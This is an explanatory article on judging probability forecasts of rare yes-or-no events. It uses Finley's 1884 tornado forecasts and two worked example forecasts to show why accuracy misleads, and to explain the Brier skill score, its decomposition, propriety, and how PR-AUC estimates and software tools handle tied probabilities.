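# The Brier skill score and precision-recall AUC for forecasts of rare yes-or-no events

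## What is a probability forecast of a rare event, and why is accuracy a poor test of it?

The Brier skill score and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) measure how good a set of forecasts of yes-or-no events is. Researchers often use them for rare events, such as the outbreak of an armed conflict, a solar flare, a recession or a day of extreme rain. The Brier skill score depends on the probabilities that the forecaster stated, while PR-AUC depends only on the order in which those probabilities rank the cases, so the forecasts that score best on one may not score best on the other. Accuracy, the share of forecasts that came out right, is a more obvious measure, but it works very badly for rare events.

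### Probabilities, outcomes and base rates

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for a particular case, such as one district on one afternoon or one country in one month. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The event could be recovery from an illness, spam in an inbox, the repayment of a loan or a solar flare, which is one of the test cases in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023). Doswell and Brooks, in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, a primer for weather forecasters, treat a yes-or-no forecast as a probability forecast that allows only 0% and 100%. On their reading, a forecaster who gives only yes-or-no forecasts implies complete certainty every time.

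A single probability forecast is neither right nor wrong. If it rains after a forecast of 10%, the forecaster has not made a mistake, because it should rain after about 10 in every 100 such forecasts. Judging the forecaster therefore requires a set of forecasts and their outcomes.

A probability forecast also needs a clear definition of what counts as a case, because the probability of an event grows with the area and period the forecast covers. Whether an event is rare therefore depends partly on how large an area and period each case covers. Doswell and Brooks point out that a tornado somewhere in the United States in a given year is practically certain. The probability of a tornado in a given square mile of Hale County, Texas, between five and six in the afternoon of 28 May is well below 1%, even though that place and time are prone to tornadoes.

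The share of cases in which the event happens is the base rate, written π. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, follow the convention of counting an event as rare if its base rate is below 5%. A forecast that always equals the base rate is called climatology, even outside weather forecasting. The base rate may be a single overall figure or one for each place or season. Doswell and Brooks call climatology a "know-nothing" forecast because a forecaster who gives the climatological value has found nothing that distinguishes today's case from one picked at random.

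Climatology, the normal frequency of an event for a given place and date, shows whether a small forecast probability is high or low. The Storm Prediction Center (SPC), the US government office that issues national outlooks for severe storms, forecasts the probability of a tornado within 25 miles of a point, in steps from 2% to 60%. Even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country, the normal daily probability peaks only slightly above 2%. In an SPC example, the normal probability for a place and date is 1%, so an outlook of 15%, which sounds low to someone who does not know the base rate, means fifteen times the usual chance.

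### Finley's tornado forecasts

The standard example of why accuracy can mislead dates from 1884. From March to May of that year, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast twice a day whether conditions in each of 18 districts east of the Rocky Mountains would be favorable for tornadoes, usually over the next eight hours. Murphy (1996) pools the results into a two-by-two table in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the dispute that followed. The cell names below apply to any yes-or-no forecast.

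| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 (true positives, TP) | 72 (false positives, FP) | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 (false negatives, FN) | 2,680 (true negatives, TN) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 cases out of 2,803, or 96.6%. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of those cases, a base rate of 1.8%. Ebert and Milne quote an August 1884 letter in *Science* which pointed out that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still average 95%. The following month, the geologist G. K. Gilbert calculated from Finley's figures that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right in 2,752 cases, or 98.2%.

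In general, a forecaster who always says no is right whenever the event fails to happen, so their accuracy is 1 − π. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) notes that with a base rate of 1%, a model can reach 99% accuracy without detecting a single event. Compared with always saying no, a forecaster who sometimes says yes gains one correct call for each true positive and loses one for each false positive, so the difference in accuracy is (TP − FP) / N, where N is the number of cases. For Finley that is (28 − 72) / 2,803, or −1.6 percentage points. Anyone whose warnings are wrong more often than right will be less accurate than someone who always says no, however hard the event is to foresee. Finley's results by month, which Murphy reprints, follow this rule. He did better than always saying no only in the eight-hour forecasts for May, where 8 of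 his 10 tornado warnings came true.

Three other ratios from the same table separate the kinds of success and error that accuracy lumps together:

- Precision is the share of cases flagged as events that turn out to be events, TP / (TP + FP). Finley's was 28 / 100, or 28%.
- Recall is the share of events that the forecaster flagged, TP / (TP + FN). Finley's was 28 / 51, or 55%.
- The false positive rate is the share of non-events that the forecaster flagged, FP / (FP + TN). Finley's was 72 / 2,752, or 2.6%.

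The names of these measures vary between fields. Recall is also called the hit rate or the true positive rate, but Ebert and Milne list "hit rate" among the names for plain accuracy. Weather forecasters call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate", and one minus precision the "false alarm ratio". Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, warns against mixing them up. Finley's false alarm rate was 2.6%, while his false alarm ratio was 72%. Both are based on the same 72 mistaken warnings, but the rate divides them by the large number of cases without a tornado, and the ratio by the hundred warnings he gave.

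Finley's forecasts were still much better than chance. Someone who scattered 100 tornado warnings at random over the 2,803 cases would expect to hit 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8 tornadoes. Finley hit 28, about fifteen times as many. Ebert and Milne conclude that he had skill, unlike a forecaster who never predicts a tornado, whose accuracy would be higher. Some of his apparent false alarms may also have been correct. He counted a warning as correct only if an observer reported a funnel cloud inside the district during the forecast period, and he admitted that his network of some 800 reporting stations could not cover the whole area. Stephenson thinks these gaps are the most likely reason Finley forecast about twice as many tornadoes as observers recorded.

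Stephenson also calculates what would have happened if Finley had withdrawn about half of his tornado warnings at random. True positives would fall from 28 to 14 and false positives from 72 to 37. Recall would drop from 55% to 27% and precision would barely change, but accuracy would rise from 96.6% to 97.4%. The forecasts would plainly be no better, especially since failing to warn of a tornado usually does far more harm than warning needlessly.

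Accuracy becomes a worse test as events get rarer. Suppose a forecaster flags B cases for every event that occurs, with recall R. Missed events then make up π(1 − R) of all cases and false alarms π(B − R), so accuracy is 1 − π(1 + B − 2R). As π approaches zero with B held fixed, accuracy approaches 1 whatever the recall. At a base rate of one in a thousand, a forecaster who flags as many cases as there are events scores 99.8% even after missing every event, compared with 100% for catching them all. Stephenson, Casati and Wilson (2004), in *Verification of Rare Extreme Events*, reach the same limit and call accuracy "pretty useless for rare event forecasts".

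### From yes-or-no calls to probabilities

Finley gave no probabilities. According to Murphy, the first reported forecasts to state uncertainty numerically were made by W. E. Cooke in Western Australia in 1906. There was already a reason to give probabilities in 1890, when Nichols argued that the more important the event, the smaller the probability that justifies a warning. A probability high enough to justify a tornado warning might be too low to mention for a shower.

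To calculate the accuracy of a probability forecast, someone first has to convert it to yes or no using a threshold, usually 50%. Dimitriadis and colleagues object to accuracy as a general measure because it uses only which side of the threshold each forecast falls on, so a forecast of 49% counts the same as one of 0.1%. For rare events, nearly all the useful variation may lie below the threshold. SPC can issue only one tornado probability above 50%, its maximum of 60%, so a 50% threshold would turn an outlook of 45% into "no tornado".

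A better test has to use the probabilities themselves, and it should consider two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration, which weather forecasters usually call "reliability", is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecast gives higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not.

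A forecast can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose a river floods on 5 days out of 100. One forecaster says 5% every day, which is the climatology forecast. Its calibration is perfect, since floods follow 5% of the 5% forecasts. It has no discrimination, because the flood days got the same number as the dry ones. A second forecaster says 60% on the five flood days and 50% on the other 95. This forecast has perfect discrimination, since every flood day ranks above every dry day, but its calibration is very poor, because floods follow all of the 60% forecasts and none of the 50% ones.

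Only the second forecaster's fault can be fixed. Anyone with a record of that forecaster's results could learn to read 60% as "flood" and 50% as "no flood", and would then have an excellent forecast if the pattern holds. The first forecaster's numbers can't be improved this way because they contain no information about which days differ from the rest. But someone who had to act on the second forecast without that record would spend half the year or more preparing for floods that never come.

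Real forecasts usually fall between these extremes. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four sets of day-ahead solar flare forecasts from 2016 and 2017. Those of the Royal Observatory of Belgium and Trinity College Dublin overpredicted, meaning that flares occurred less often than the stated probabilities implied. Those of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had excellent calibration and the best discrimination of the four, so the best set was easy to choose. The choice is harder when no set is best in both respects.

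### Two calibrated forecasts of the same events

Suppose the event happens in 100 of 10,000 cases, so π is 1%. Two forecasters each sort the cases into a few groups and assign the same probability to every case in a group.

| Forecast | Stated probability | Cases | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 |
| A | 10% | 500 | 50 |
| A | about 0.1% | 9,450 | 10 |
| B | 40% | 240 | 96 |
| B | about 0.04% | 9,760 | 4 |

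Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. In A's top group, 40 of 50 cases are events, matching its forecast of 80%, and the rates also match in every other row (the two small percentages are rounded). Miscalibration therefore cannot explain a preference for either forecast. They differ in how they divide the same hundred events among their groups.

Forecast A identifies 50 cases in which the event is much more likely than not, while B identifies none. But most of the events fall outside those 50 cases, and half of all events are in a group of 500 where the event occurs in only one case in ten. Forecast B places 96 of the 100 events in 240 cases, but does not separate them from the 144 non-events there. To cover 90 events with A, a user would have to take its top two groups, 550 cases in all.

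Accuracy at the usual 50% threshold doesn't help us judge B. Because B never goes above 40%, the threshold turns all its forecasts into "no". This gives B the same 99% accuracy that anyone can get at this base rate by always saying "no", and ignores the fact that B picked out a group containing nearly all the events. Still, it is not obvious whether a sensible measure would rank A first for its few confident forecasts or B for covering more of the events.

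## What does the Brier skill score measure when events are rare?

In 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a score that uses the stated probabilities directly and needs no threshold. For each case, take the difference between the probability and the outcome and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all N cases:

BS = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability stated for case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. (Brier's original version also counted the squared error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every score.)

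For a rare event, almost any sensible forecast gets a low Brier score. Climatology, the forecast that always states the base rate π, is off by 1 − π when the event happens and by π when it does not. Its Brier score is therefore π(1 − π)² + (1 − π)π², which simplifies to π(1 − π). At a base rate of 1%, climatology scores 0.0099, while forecasts A and B from the previous section score 0.0063 and 0.0062. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect, all three scores look excellent, and A and B look almost the same.

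The Brier skill score (BSS) puts these numbers on a more useful scale by dividing by the score of a reference forecast, here climatology:

BSS = 1 − BS / BS(reference)

A BSS of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did as well as the reference, and a negative value means it did worse. Dividing by the reference's Brier score matters whenever base rates differ. *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020), for example, uses a base rate of 3.2% for stronger flares alone and 19.6% when weaker ones are included. A Brier score of 0.03 would give a BSS of 0.03 at the first base rate and 0.81 at the second.

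### The two forecasts scored

The full calculation for forecast A, which covers 10,000 cases with 100 events, is as follows.

| Stated probability | Squared errors, events | Squared errors, non-events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 × 0.2² = 1.6 | 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 | 450 × 0.1² = 4.5 | 45.0 |
| about 0.1% | 10 × 0.999² = 9.98 | 9,440 × 0.001² = 0.01 | 9.99 |

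A's squared errors total 62.99, so its Brier score is 62.99 / 10,000 = 0.0063 and its BSS is 1 − 0.0063 / 0.0099 = 0.364. Most of that total comes from the 50 events to which A gave a probability of only 10%. B's squared errors total 61.60, which gives a BSS of 0.378.

B's total is better than A's by only 1.39, and a single event that follows a forecast near zero adds almost 1 to a total. If two of the events in B's 40% group had instead fallen among its near-zero cases, with A's results unchanged, A would have been ahead.

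The reference in this calculation is the base rate of the same 10,000 cases, which is a common choice. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, uses it to score forecasts of extremes, and *Radar Maxima* (2025) uses it for heavy rain. *Radar Maxima* warns that forecasting the base rate is less trivial than it appears. No forecaster knows a sample's base rate until the sample is complete. A climatology that varies by place or season would usually be harder to beat and would give a different BSS.

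### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score is the sum of three parts, each of which describes something different about the forecast. Put all the cases with the same stated probability into one group. Let wₖ be the share of cases in group k, pₖ the probability stated for them and oₖ the observed frequency of the event among them. The parts are then:

- Reliability = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²
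- Resolution = Σ wₖ(oₖ − π)²
- Uncertainty = π(1 − π)

and BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this from the average squared error in a group, which is oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ², or equivalently (pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ). The average of the first term over the groups is the reliability. The second average is the uncertainty minus the resolution, because the total variance of the outcomes is the variance within groups plus the variance between them.

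Despite the name, a lower reliability is better, and a well-calibrated forecast has a reliability of 0. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the terms by considering a recalibrated forecast, in which each stated probability is replaced with the frequency observed in its group. Reliability is how much this recalibration would improve the Brier score, resolution is how much the recalibrated forecast beats climatology, and uncertainty is the Brier score of climatology.

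Dividing by the uncertainty gives the skill score:

BSS = (resolution − reliability) / uncertainty

A forecast therefore beats climatology only if its resolution is greater than its reliability term. The flood forecaster in the previous section, who said 60% on flood days and 50% on all others, misses this condition by a wide margin. The resolution is 0.0475, which equals the uncertainty and is the highest possible value, but the reliability term is 0.2455, so the BSS is −4.17. After recalibration, the same forecast would have a BSS of 1.

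A smaller fault can also make a forecast score worse than always stating the base rate. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs an event whose true probability is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% or 55%. The forecaster says 100% when the true probability is 55% and otherwise states the true probability. The reliability term (0.0338) exceeds the resolution (0.0292), so the forecast does slightly worse than always saying 30%.

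A and B are perfectly calibrated, so their reliability term is zero and their BSS depends on resolution alone. Resolution is 0.00360 for A and 0.00374 for B. A's top group, only 50 of the 10,000 cases, supplies 87% of A's resolution, while its 9,450 near-zero cases supply 2%. A forecast can't go far below a base rate of 1%, and squaring that small distance makes it smaller still. Correctly saying that an event is almost impossible therefore adds very little to the score. Nearly all of the score comes from the few cases where the forecaster raises the probability far above the base rate and turns out to be right.

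This also makes the usual way of estimating the three parts risky for rare events. When forecasts take many different values, researchers often sort them into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that the three parts then add up to the Brier score only if all forecasts within each bin are equal. In their example, forecasts of sea surface temperature in the Pacific, the sum was up to 25% too high with few bins. For a rare event, most forecasts may fall in the lowest bin. If both of A's lower groups fell in a 0–10% bin, A's resolution would appear to be 0.00314 instead of 0.00360, and a BSS calculated from the parts would be 0.317 instead of 0.364. Calculating the BSS from the unbinned forecasts avoids the problem.

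### The cost of bias

A forecaster who always states the same probability c has no resolution, so the BSS is −(c − π)² / [π(1 − π)]. For someone who always says 3% when the event happens 1% of the time, that is −0.0004 / 0.0099, or about −0.04. If A, a good forecast, also had two percentage points added to every probability, its BSS would fall by about the same amount, from 0.364 to 0.323.

Whether this penalty is heavy or light depends on whether the error is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. An error of two percentage points lowers the BSS by 0.04 at a base rate of 1%, but by 0.40 at a base rate of 0.1%, because the divisor is about ten times smaller. An overestimate by a factor of three also lowers the BSS by 0.04 at a base rate of 1%, but by only 0.004 at 0.1%, which is almost no penalty for a large relative error.

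The penalty also depends only on the size of the error, not its direction. Always saying 0% for a 1% event gives a BSS of −0.01, which is better than the −0.04 for always saying 3%. *The problem with the Brier score* objects to this with an example in which an event has a probability of 10%, one forecaster says 0% and another says 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.1 and 0.1125, so the forecaster who called the event impossible gets the better score. The paper concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to choose between two forecasts, because it uses absolute differences where people intuitively compare ratios.

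The example is correct, but the conclusion goes too far. A forecast of 10%, the true probability, would have an expected score of 0.09 and beat both. The Brier score can mislead when both forecasts are wrong, because which one is worse depends on how they would be used. For someone who must never be caught unprepared, 0% is the more dangerous forecast. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, becomes infinitely bad if a single event follows a forecast of 0%. Anyone who uses the BSS for rare events should at least check separately for events that were forecast at 0%.

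### The average probability given to events

For a calibrated forecast, the BSS has a simple interpretation. Let m be the average probability that the forecaster stated before events that happened. In a group with stated probability p, a share p of the cases are events, so events are found among the forecasts in proportion to p. The average over events is therefore

m = (average of p² over all cases) / π

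Resolution is the variance of p, which is the average of p² minus π². Substituting πm for the average of p² turns this into π(m − π). Dividing by the uncertainty, π(1 − π), gives BSS = (m − π) / (1 − π), or

m = π + (1 − π) BSS

Forecast A gave 80% to 40 of the events that happened, 10% to 50 and about 0.1% to the other 10, an average of 37.0%. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.364, which is also 37.0%. B's average is 38.4%, so its narrow lead means it gave those events slightly higher probabilities on average.

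When π is small, m and the BSS are nearly equal. At a base rate of 1%, they differ by at most one percentage point for any calibrated forecast. To reach a BSS of 0.5, a forecaster must have given an average probability of about 50% before events that happen only once in a hundred cases, without giving too many high probabilities to cases where no event happened. A BSS of 0.9 requires an average of about 90%.

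This is why high values are hard to reach. Suppose a forecaster gives 1,000 of the 10,000 cases a 10% chance each and the rest 0%, and all 100 events fall among the 1,000. The forecaster has correctly ruled out nine-tenths of the cases and identified a group with ten times the usual risk, yet the BSS is only 0.09. At this base rate, no calibrated forecast with probabilities of 10% or less can score higher.

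Medical statisticians know the same relation in another form, in which the BSS of a calibrated forecast equals the average probability given to events minus the average given to non-events. Gleiss (2025), in *Visualizing a marker's degrees of necessity and of sufficiency*, reports both averages for 578 Covid-19 patients, of whom 14.7% died in hospital after their fourth day. A model that used only age gave an average risk of 33.1% to those who died and 11.5% to the others, a gap of 0.216. Using this gap as the BSS in the formula gives 0.147 + 0.853 × 0.216 = 0.331, which matches the average risk for the patients who died.

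The interpretation fails when the forecast is not calibrated. The flood forecaster with a BSS of −4.17 gave days with floods an average probability of 60%. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023) provide a less artificial example in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*. They fitted models to samples of 50 or 100 cases and tested them on 100,000 new ones. Where the predictors had real effects, ordinary logistic regression produced the widest gap between the average probabilities for events and non-events, partly because its probabilities were too extreme. But it had the worst Brier scores throughout. Ridge regression, which pulls the probabilities toward the base rate, produced the narrowest gap and had the best Brier scores in all but one of the twelve set-ups.

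### What perfect probabilities score

A BSS of 1 requires a forecaster to say 100% before every event and 0% otherwise. If outcomes are partly random, even someone who knew the true probability of every case could not reach it. Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* that a skill score should ideally measure progress toward the score those true probabilities would get. But nobody knows that score for real events, so we cannot tell from a BSS of 0.36 how much room for improvement remains.

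*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) tests five common beliefs about the Brier score using simulated data, where the true probabilities are known, with 5,000 simulations for each setting. Some settings used probabilities from simple mathematical distributions. Two used models fitted to a US health survey, one for osteoporosis (base rate 7%) and one for smoking (base rate 26.3%).

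A model can forecast the true probabilities and still have a Brier score above 0. Such forecasts had a median score of 0.054 for osteoporosis and 0.168 for smoking. A score of 0 requires every forecast to be 0% or 100% and correct, so Hoessly regards an observed score of 0 as a likely sign of overfitting or a mistake.

A useful model can score only slightly better than climatology. In samples of 1,000, the perfect osteoporosis probabilities beat climatology by a median of only 0.011. Climatology scores about 0.065 at that base rate, so the BSS is roughly 0.17. These probabilities would have given the people who had osteoporosis an average risk of about 23%, and no other forecast based on the same information could have a better expected score.

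In small samples, even perfect probabilities can score worse than climatology, which contradicts another of the beliefs. With samples of 300, this happened in 1.9% of the osteoporosis simulations and in 6.0% of those where the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 20%. Real forecasts are never perfect, so these rates are lower limits for them. Hoessly cites a review of clinical prediction models in which a quarter of the studies had about 350 cases or fewer.

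Hoessly also shows that a lower Brier score need not mean a better model when the models face different cases. An osteoporosis forecast that was ten percentage points too high for everybody scored 0.064, far below the 0.168 of the perfect smoking forecast. This can happen even when the base rates match. In two settings with a base rate of 50%, a forecast with random errors of up to 20 percentage points scored 0.179, while perfect probabilities scored 0.200 in a population whose true risks lay closer together. The BSS would not solve this, because it divides by the Brier score of climatology, which is 0.25 in both settings, and so adjusts for the base rate but not for how predictable the individual cases are.

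Finally, a low Brier score does not necessarily indicate good calibration. The biased osteoporosis forecast put the average risk at about 17% when it was 7%, and this raised its Brier score by only 0.01. Its BSS would be about 0.02, still just above zero. A reader could not tell from that number alone whether the forecaster had no information or had good information and a large bias. Reporting reliability and resolution separately would show the difference.

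### Does the score reward honest probabilities?

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score only by stating the probability they believe, which is not true of accuracy. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2% expects a score of 0.0196 from stating 2% and 0.0205 from stating 5%.

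Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only the honest forecast has the best expected score. A score that averaged the absolute differences between forecast and outcome, instead of their squares, would not be strictly proper. Anyone who believed the probability was below 50% would do best by forecasting 0%, which for a rare event could mean forecasting 0% every time.

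Dividing by a reference score can make a proper score improper. According to Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, the BSS remains proper if the reference score is a constant fixed from other data. If the reference is the sample's base rate, the divisor depends on the same outcomes as the forecast's score. An error then counts for more in samples with few events than in samples with many, so a forecaster can improve their expected score by reporting probabilities that differ from their beliefs.

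The forecast with the best expected BSS can differ from the forecaster's belief by an amount that depends on the number of cases. Suppose a forecaster believes that each case independently has a 1% chance of being an event and will state one probability for all of them. With 100 cases, the probability with the best expected BSS is about 1.3%. The score is undefined if no event happens, as in 37% of such samples, so the forecaster should consider only samples with at least one event. With 1,000 cases, the best probability is about 0.9%, because samples with unusually few events now carry the most weight. With 10,000 cases, it is 0.99%. This agrees with Murphy's result, reported by Gneiting and Raftery and by Jolliffe and Stephenson, that the gain from misstating one's beliefs disappears as the number of independent forecasts grows. The loss of propriety hardly matters in a large study, but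 it could matter in one with only a handful of events.

An outside climatology has the same problem if the skill score divides by its actual Brier score on the test cases, which varies with the number of events. Its long-run score, π(1 − π), is constant.

The ratio can also be biased in small samples. Wheatcroft simulated pairs of forecasts that were equally good by construction, so the true skill of one relative to the other was zero. In finite samples, the average BSS was biased in favor of the reference, while the difference between the two Brier scores showed no such bias. Wheatcroft therefore recommends reporting the difference. This is enough to compare two forecasts of the same cases, because they share a reference and the BSS ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. But A's advantage over climatology, a difference of 0.0036, means little to a reader who doesn't know the base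 rate, so it makes sense to report the BSS as well.

A drawback of propriety is that equally uninformed forecasts can receive different scores. Always forecasting 1% gives a BSS of 0, while always forecasting 3% gives −0.04. If someone shuffled A's probabilities at random among the 10,000 cases, the expected BSS would be −0.364, although the shuffled forecast would be no less informative than climatology. One might prefer an equitable score, which treats all uninformed forecasts alike. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that no score that averages separate scores for each case can be both proper and equitable. An equitable score must give every constant forecast the same expected score, whereas a strictly proper score must give the best expected score to the constant the forecaster believes. They consider propriety more important, and suggest crediting a forecast with skill only if it beats the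 best uninformed forecast. For the Brier score, that is the constant forecast equal to the base rate.

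## What does the area under the precision-recall curve measure when events are rare?

PR-AUC depends only on how a forecast ranks the cases, so, unlike the Brier skill score, it is the same for someone who always says 3% as for someone who always says 1%. The calculation starts with a high threshold that flags only the cases with the highest stated probability, then lowers it step by step. Each threshold gives one value of precision, the share of flagged cases that are events, and one of recall, the share of events that are flagged.

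### The curves for A and B

Forecast A states three different probabilities and forecast B states two, so A's curve has three points and B's has two.

| Forecast | Lowest probability flagged | Cases flagged | Events among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| A | 10% | 550 | 90 | 90% | 16.4% |
| A | about 0.1% | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| B | 40% | 240 | 96 | 96% | 40% |
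| B | about 0.04% | 10,000 | 100 | 100% | 1% |

The curve plots precision against recall. It ends at a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the base rate, because the lowest threshold flags every case. Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, shows that precision at the start of the curve can be anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on how often the event happens among the highest-ranked cases. With real data, this part of the curve is also the least certain, because the first precision value is 1 if the top-ranked case is an event and 0 if it is not.

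Weather forecasters plot precision and recall on a performance diagram, where they call precision the "success ratio". Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024), in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, warn against using the diagram to decide which probability forecast is best overall. It shows only discrimination, and forecasters who know they will be judged by it may do better by stating probabilities that differ from their real beliefs.

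The usual estimate of the area is average precision (AP). It multiplies the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there:

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) Pₖ

Here Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision at threshold k, and recall starts from 0. The AP of A is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.164 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.403, and the AP of B is 0.96 × 0.4 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.384. A therefore has the higher AP, although B had the slightly higher BSS.

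In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, Boyd, Eng and Page interpret AP using an event picked at random. AP is the share of events among all cases that the forecast ranks at least as high as the picked event, averaged over every possible pick. With A, the picked event has a 40% chance of being in the top group, where the share is 80%, and a 50% chance of being in the middle group, where it is only 16.4%.

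### Uninformative forecasts and relabelled probabilities

If someone ranks the cases at random, the expected precision is the base rate, π, at every threshold. The expected curve is therefore a flat line at π, and the area under it is π. A constant forecast also has an area of π, because all its cases tie and its only threshold has a recall of 1 and a precision of π. A's score of 0.403 is far above this baseline, which is 0.01 here.

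In small samples, a random ranking scores somewhat more than π on average, because each event counts toward the precision at its own place in the list. The expected AP of a random ranking of A's 10,000 cases is 0.011. With one event among 100 cases, AP is 1 divided by the event's rank, and the average over all possible ranks is 0.052, five times the base rate. A ranking that put every event last would still score about 0.005 on A's cases.

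In *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*, Hughes-Oliver (2018) proves that the curve stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores. If A's forecaster replaced 80%, 10% and 0.1% with 99%, 98% and 97%, AP would still be 0.403, but the BSS would fall from 0.364 to about −93. The flood forecaster with a BSS of −4.17 has a PR-AUC of 1.

The relabelling must keep different probabilities different. If A's forecaster gave all 550 cases in the top two groups the same probability, AP would drop to 0.148, because the forecast would no longer separate the 50 best cases from the rest.

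PR-AUC therefore can't show whether events forecast at 80% happen 80% of the time. Someone choosing which cases to inspect may not need to know this, but someone deciding whether a particular risk is high enough to act on does. A forecaster judged only on PR-AUC also has no reason to state the probabilities they believe, since any numbers in the same order get the same score.

### Ties, straight lines and software

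Many rare-event forecasts use a limited set of probabilities, like those in the Storm Prediction Center's tornado outlooks, so a lot of cases get the same probability. The area then depends on how the evaluator handles these ties.

AP handles tied scores by treating each tied group as a whole. The formula in *Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) defines the precision for an event as the number of events that score at least as high as it does, divided by the number of cases that do. Every event in A's middle group therefore gets a precision of 90 / 550, as if a user had to flag all 500 cases in that group or none.

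A user could also flag part of a group at random. Flagging A's top group and a random half of its middle group would catch, on average, 40 + 25 = 65 events in 300 cases, a precision of 21.7%. But a straight line between the two points on A's curve gives a precision of 48% at that recall, more than twice what the user would get.

Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, explain the error. Between two thresholds, true positives and false positives both grow steadily, but precision is a ratio of the two and does not change in a straight line. If the higher threshold gives TP₁ and FP₁ and the lower one TP₂ and FP₂, the precision after x further true positives is

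(TP₁ + x) / (TP₁ + x + FP₁ + s·x), where s = (FP₂ − FP₁) / (TP₂ − TP₁)

In A's middle group, s is 450 / 50 = 9, so each additional event adds nine false positives. Precision drops quickly at first and then levels off. Drawing straight lines between points can therefore cause a large error in the area when the points are far apart. Davis and Goadrich considered a data set with 433 events and 56,164 non-events, and a curve with one known point, at a recall of 2% and a precision of 100%. The correct area was 0.031, but straight lines gave 0.50.

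Applied to the two forecasts and to one that always says 1%, the methods give these areas:

| Method | A | B | Always 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.403 | 0.384 | 0.010 |
| Correct interpolation within tied groups | 0.457 | 0.385 | 0.010 |
| Straight lines, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.610 | 0.680 | 0.505 |

The first two methods differ for A because its middle group adds 0.082 to the area with AP and 0.134 with interpolation. They agree on the top group of each forecast, since a random part of that group has the same expected precision as the whole. B has 96 of its 100 events in its top group, so its score hardly changes between the two methods. Both methods are defensible, but A leads B by 0.018 with AP and by 0.071 with interpolation. Straight lines put B ahead of A and give a forecast with no information an area of 0.505.

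Some widely used software draws these straight lines. In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools that they estimate researchers have used in more than 3,000 published studies. In one test, a classifier labelled whether cells were of a certain type, so its scores took only two values. The ten tools gave six different areas for it, from 0.416 to 0.684. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked first under three of the tools' settings and last under seven.

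One of the tools breaks ties by the order of the cases in the input file. If a file listed the events before the non-events, this would raise A's average precision to 0.848 and B's to 0.976. Chen and colleagues advise authors to avoid joining points on the curve with straight lines and to state which tool, version and method they used.

Boyd and his co-authors tested eight estimators on simulated data with a known true area. They recommend average precision and two others, one of which interpolates correctly through the median precision at each recall. Most of the eight approached the true area as the sample grew, but one that keeps only the best-performing thresholds was still too high with 10,000 cases, probably because it selects those thresholds using the outcomes. With only ten events, most of the estimators tended to overstate the area.

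The scores in those simulations were continuous, with hardly any ties. For a forecast like A, more data would not make the methods' estimates converge. If A covered a million cases in the same proportions, AP would still be 0.403 and the interpolated area 0.457. Readers therefore need to know which estimator a study used when it reports a PR-AUC for grouped probabilities.

### Which ranking mistakes cost the most?

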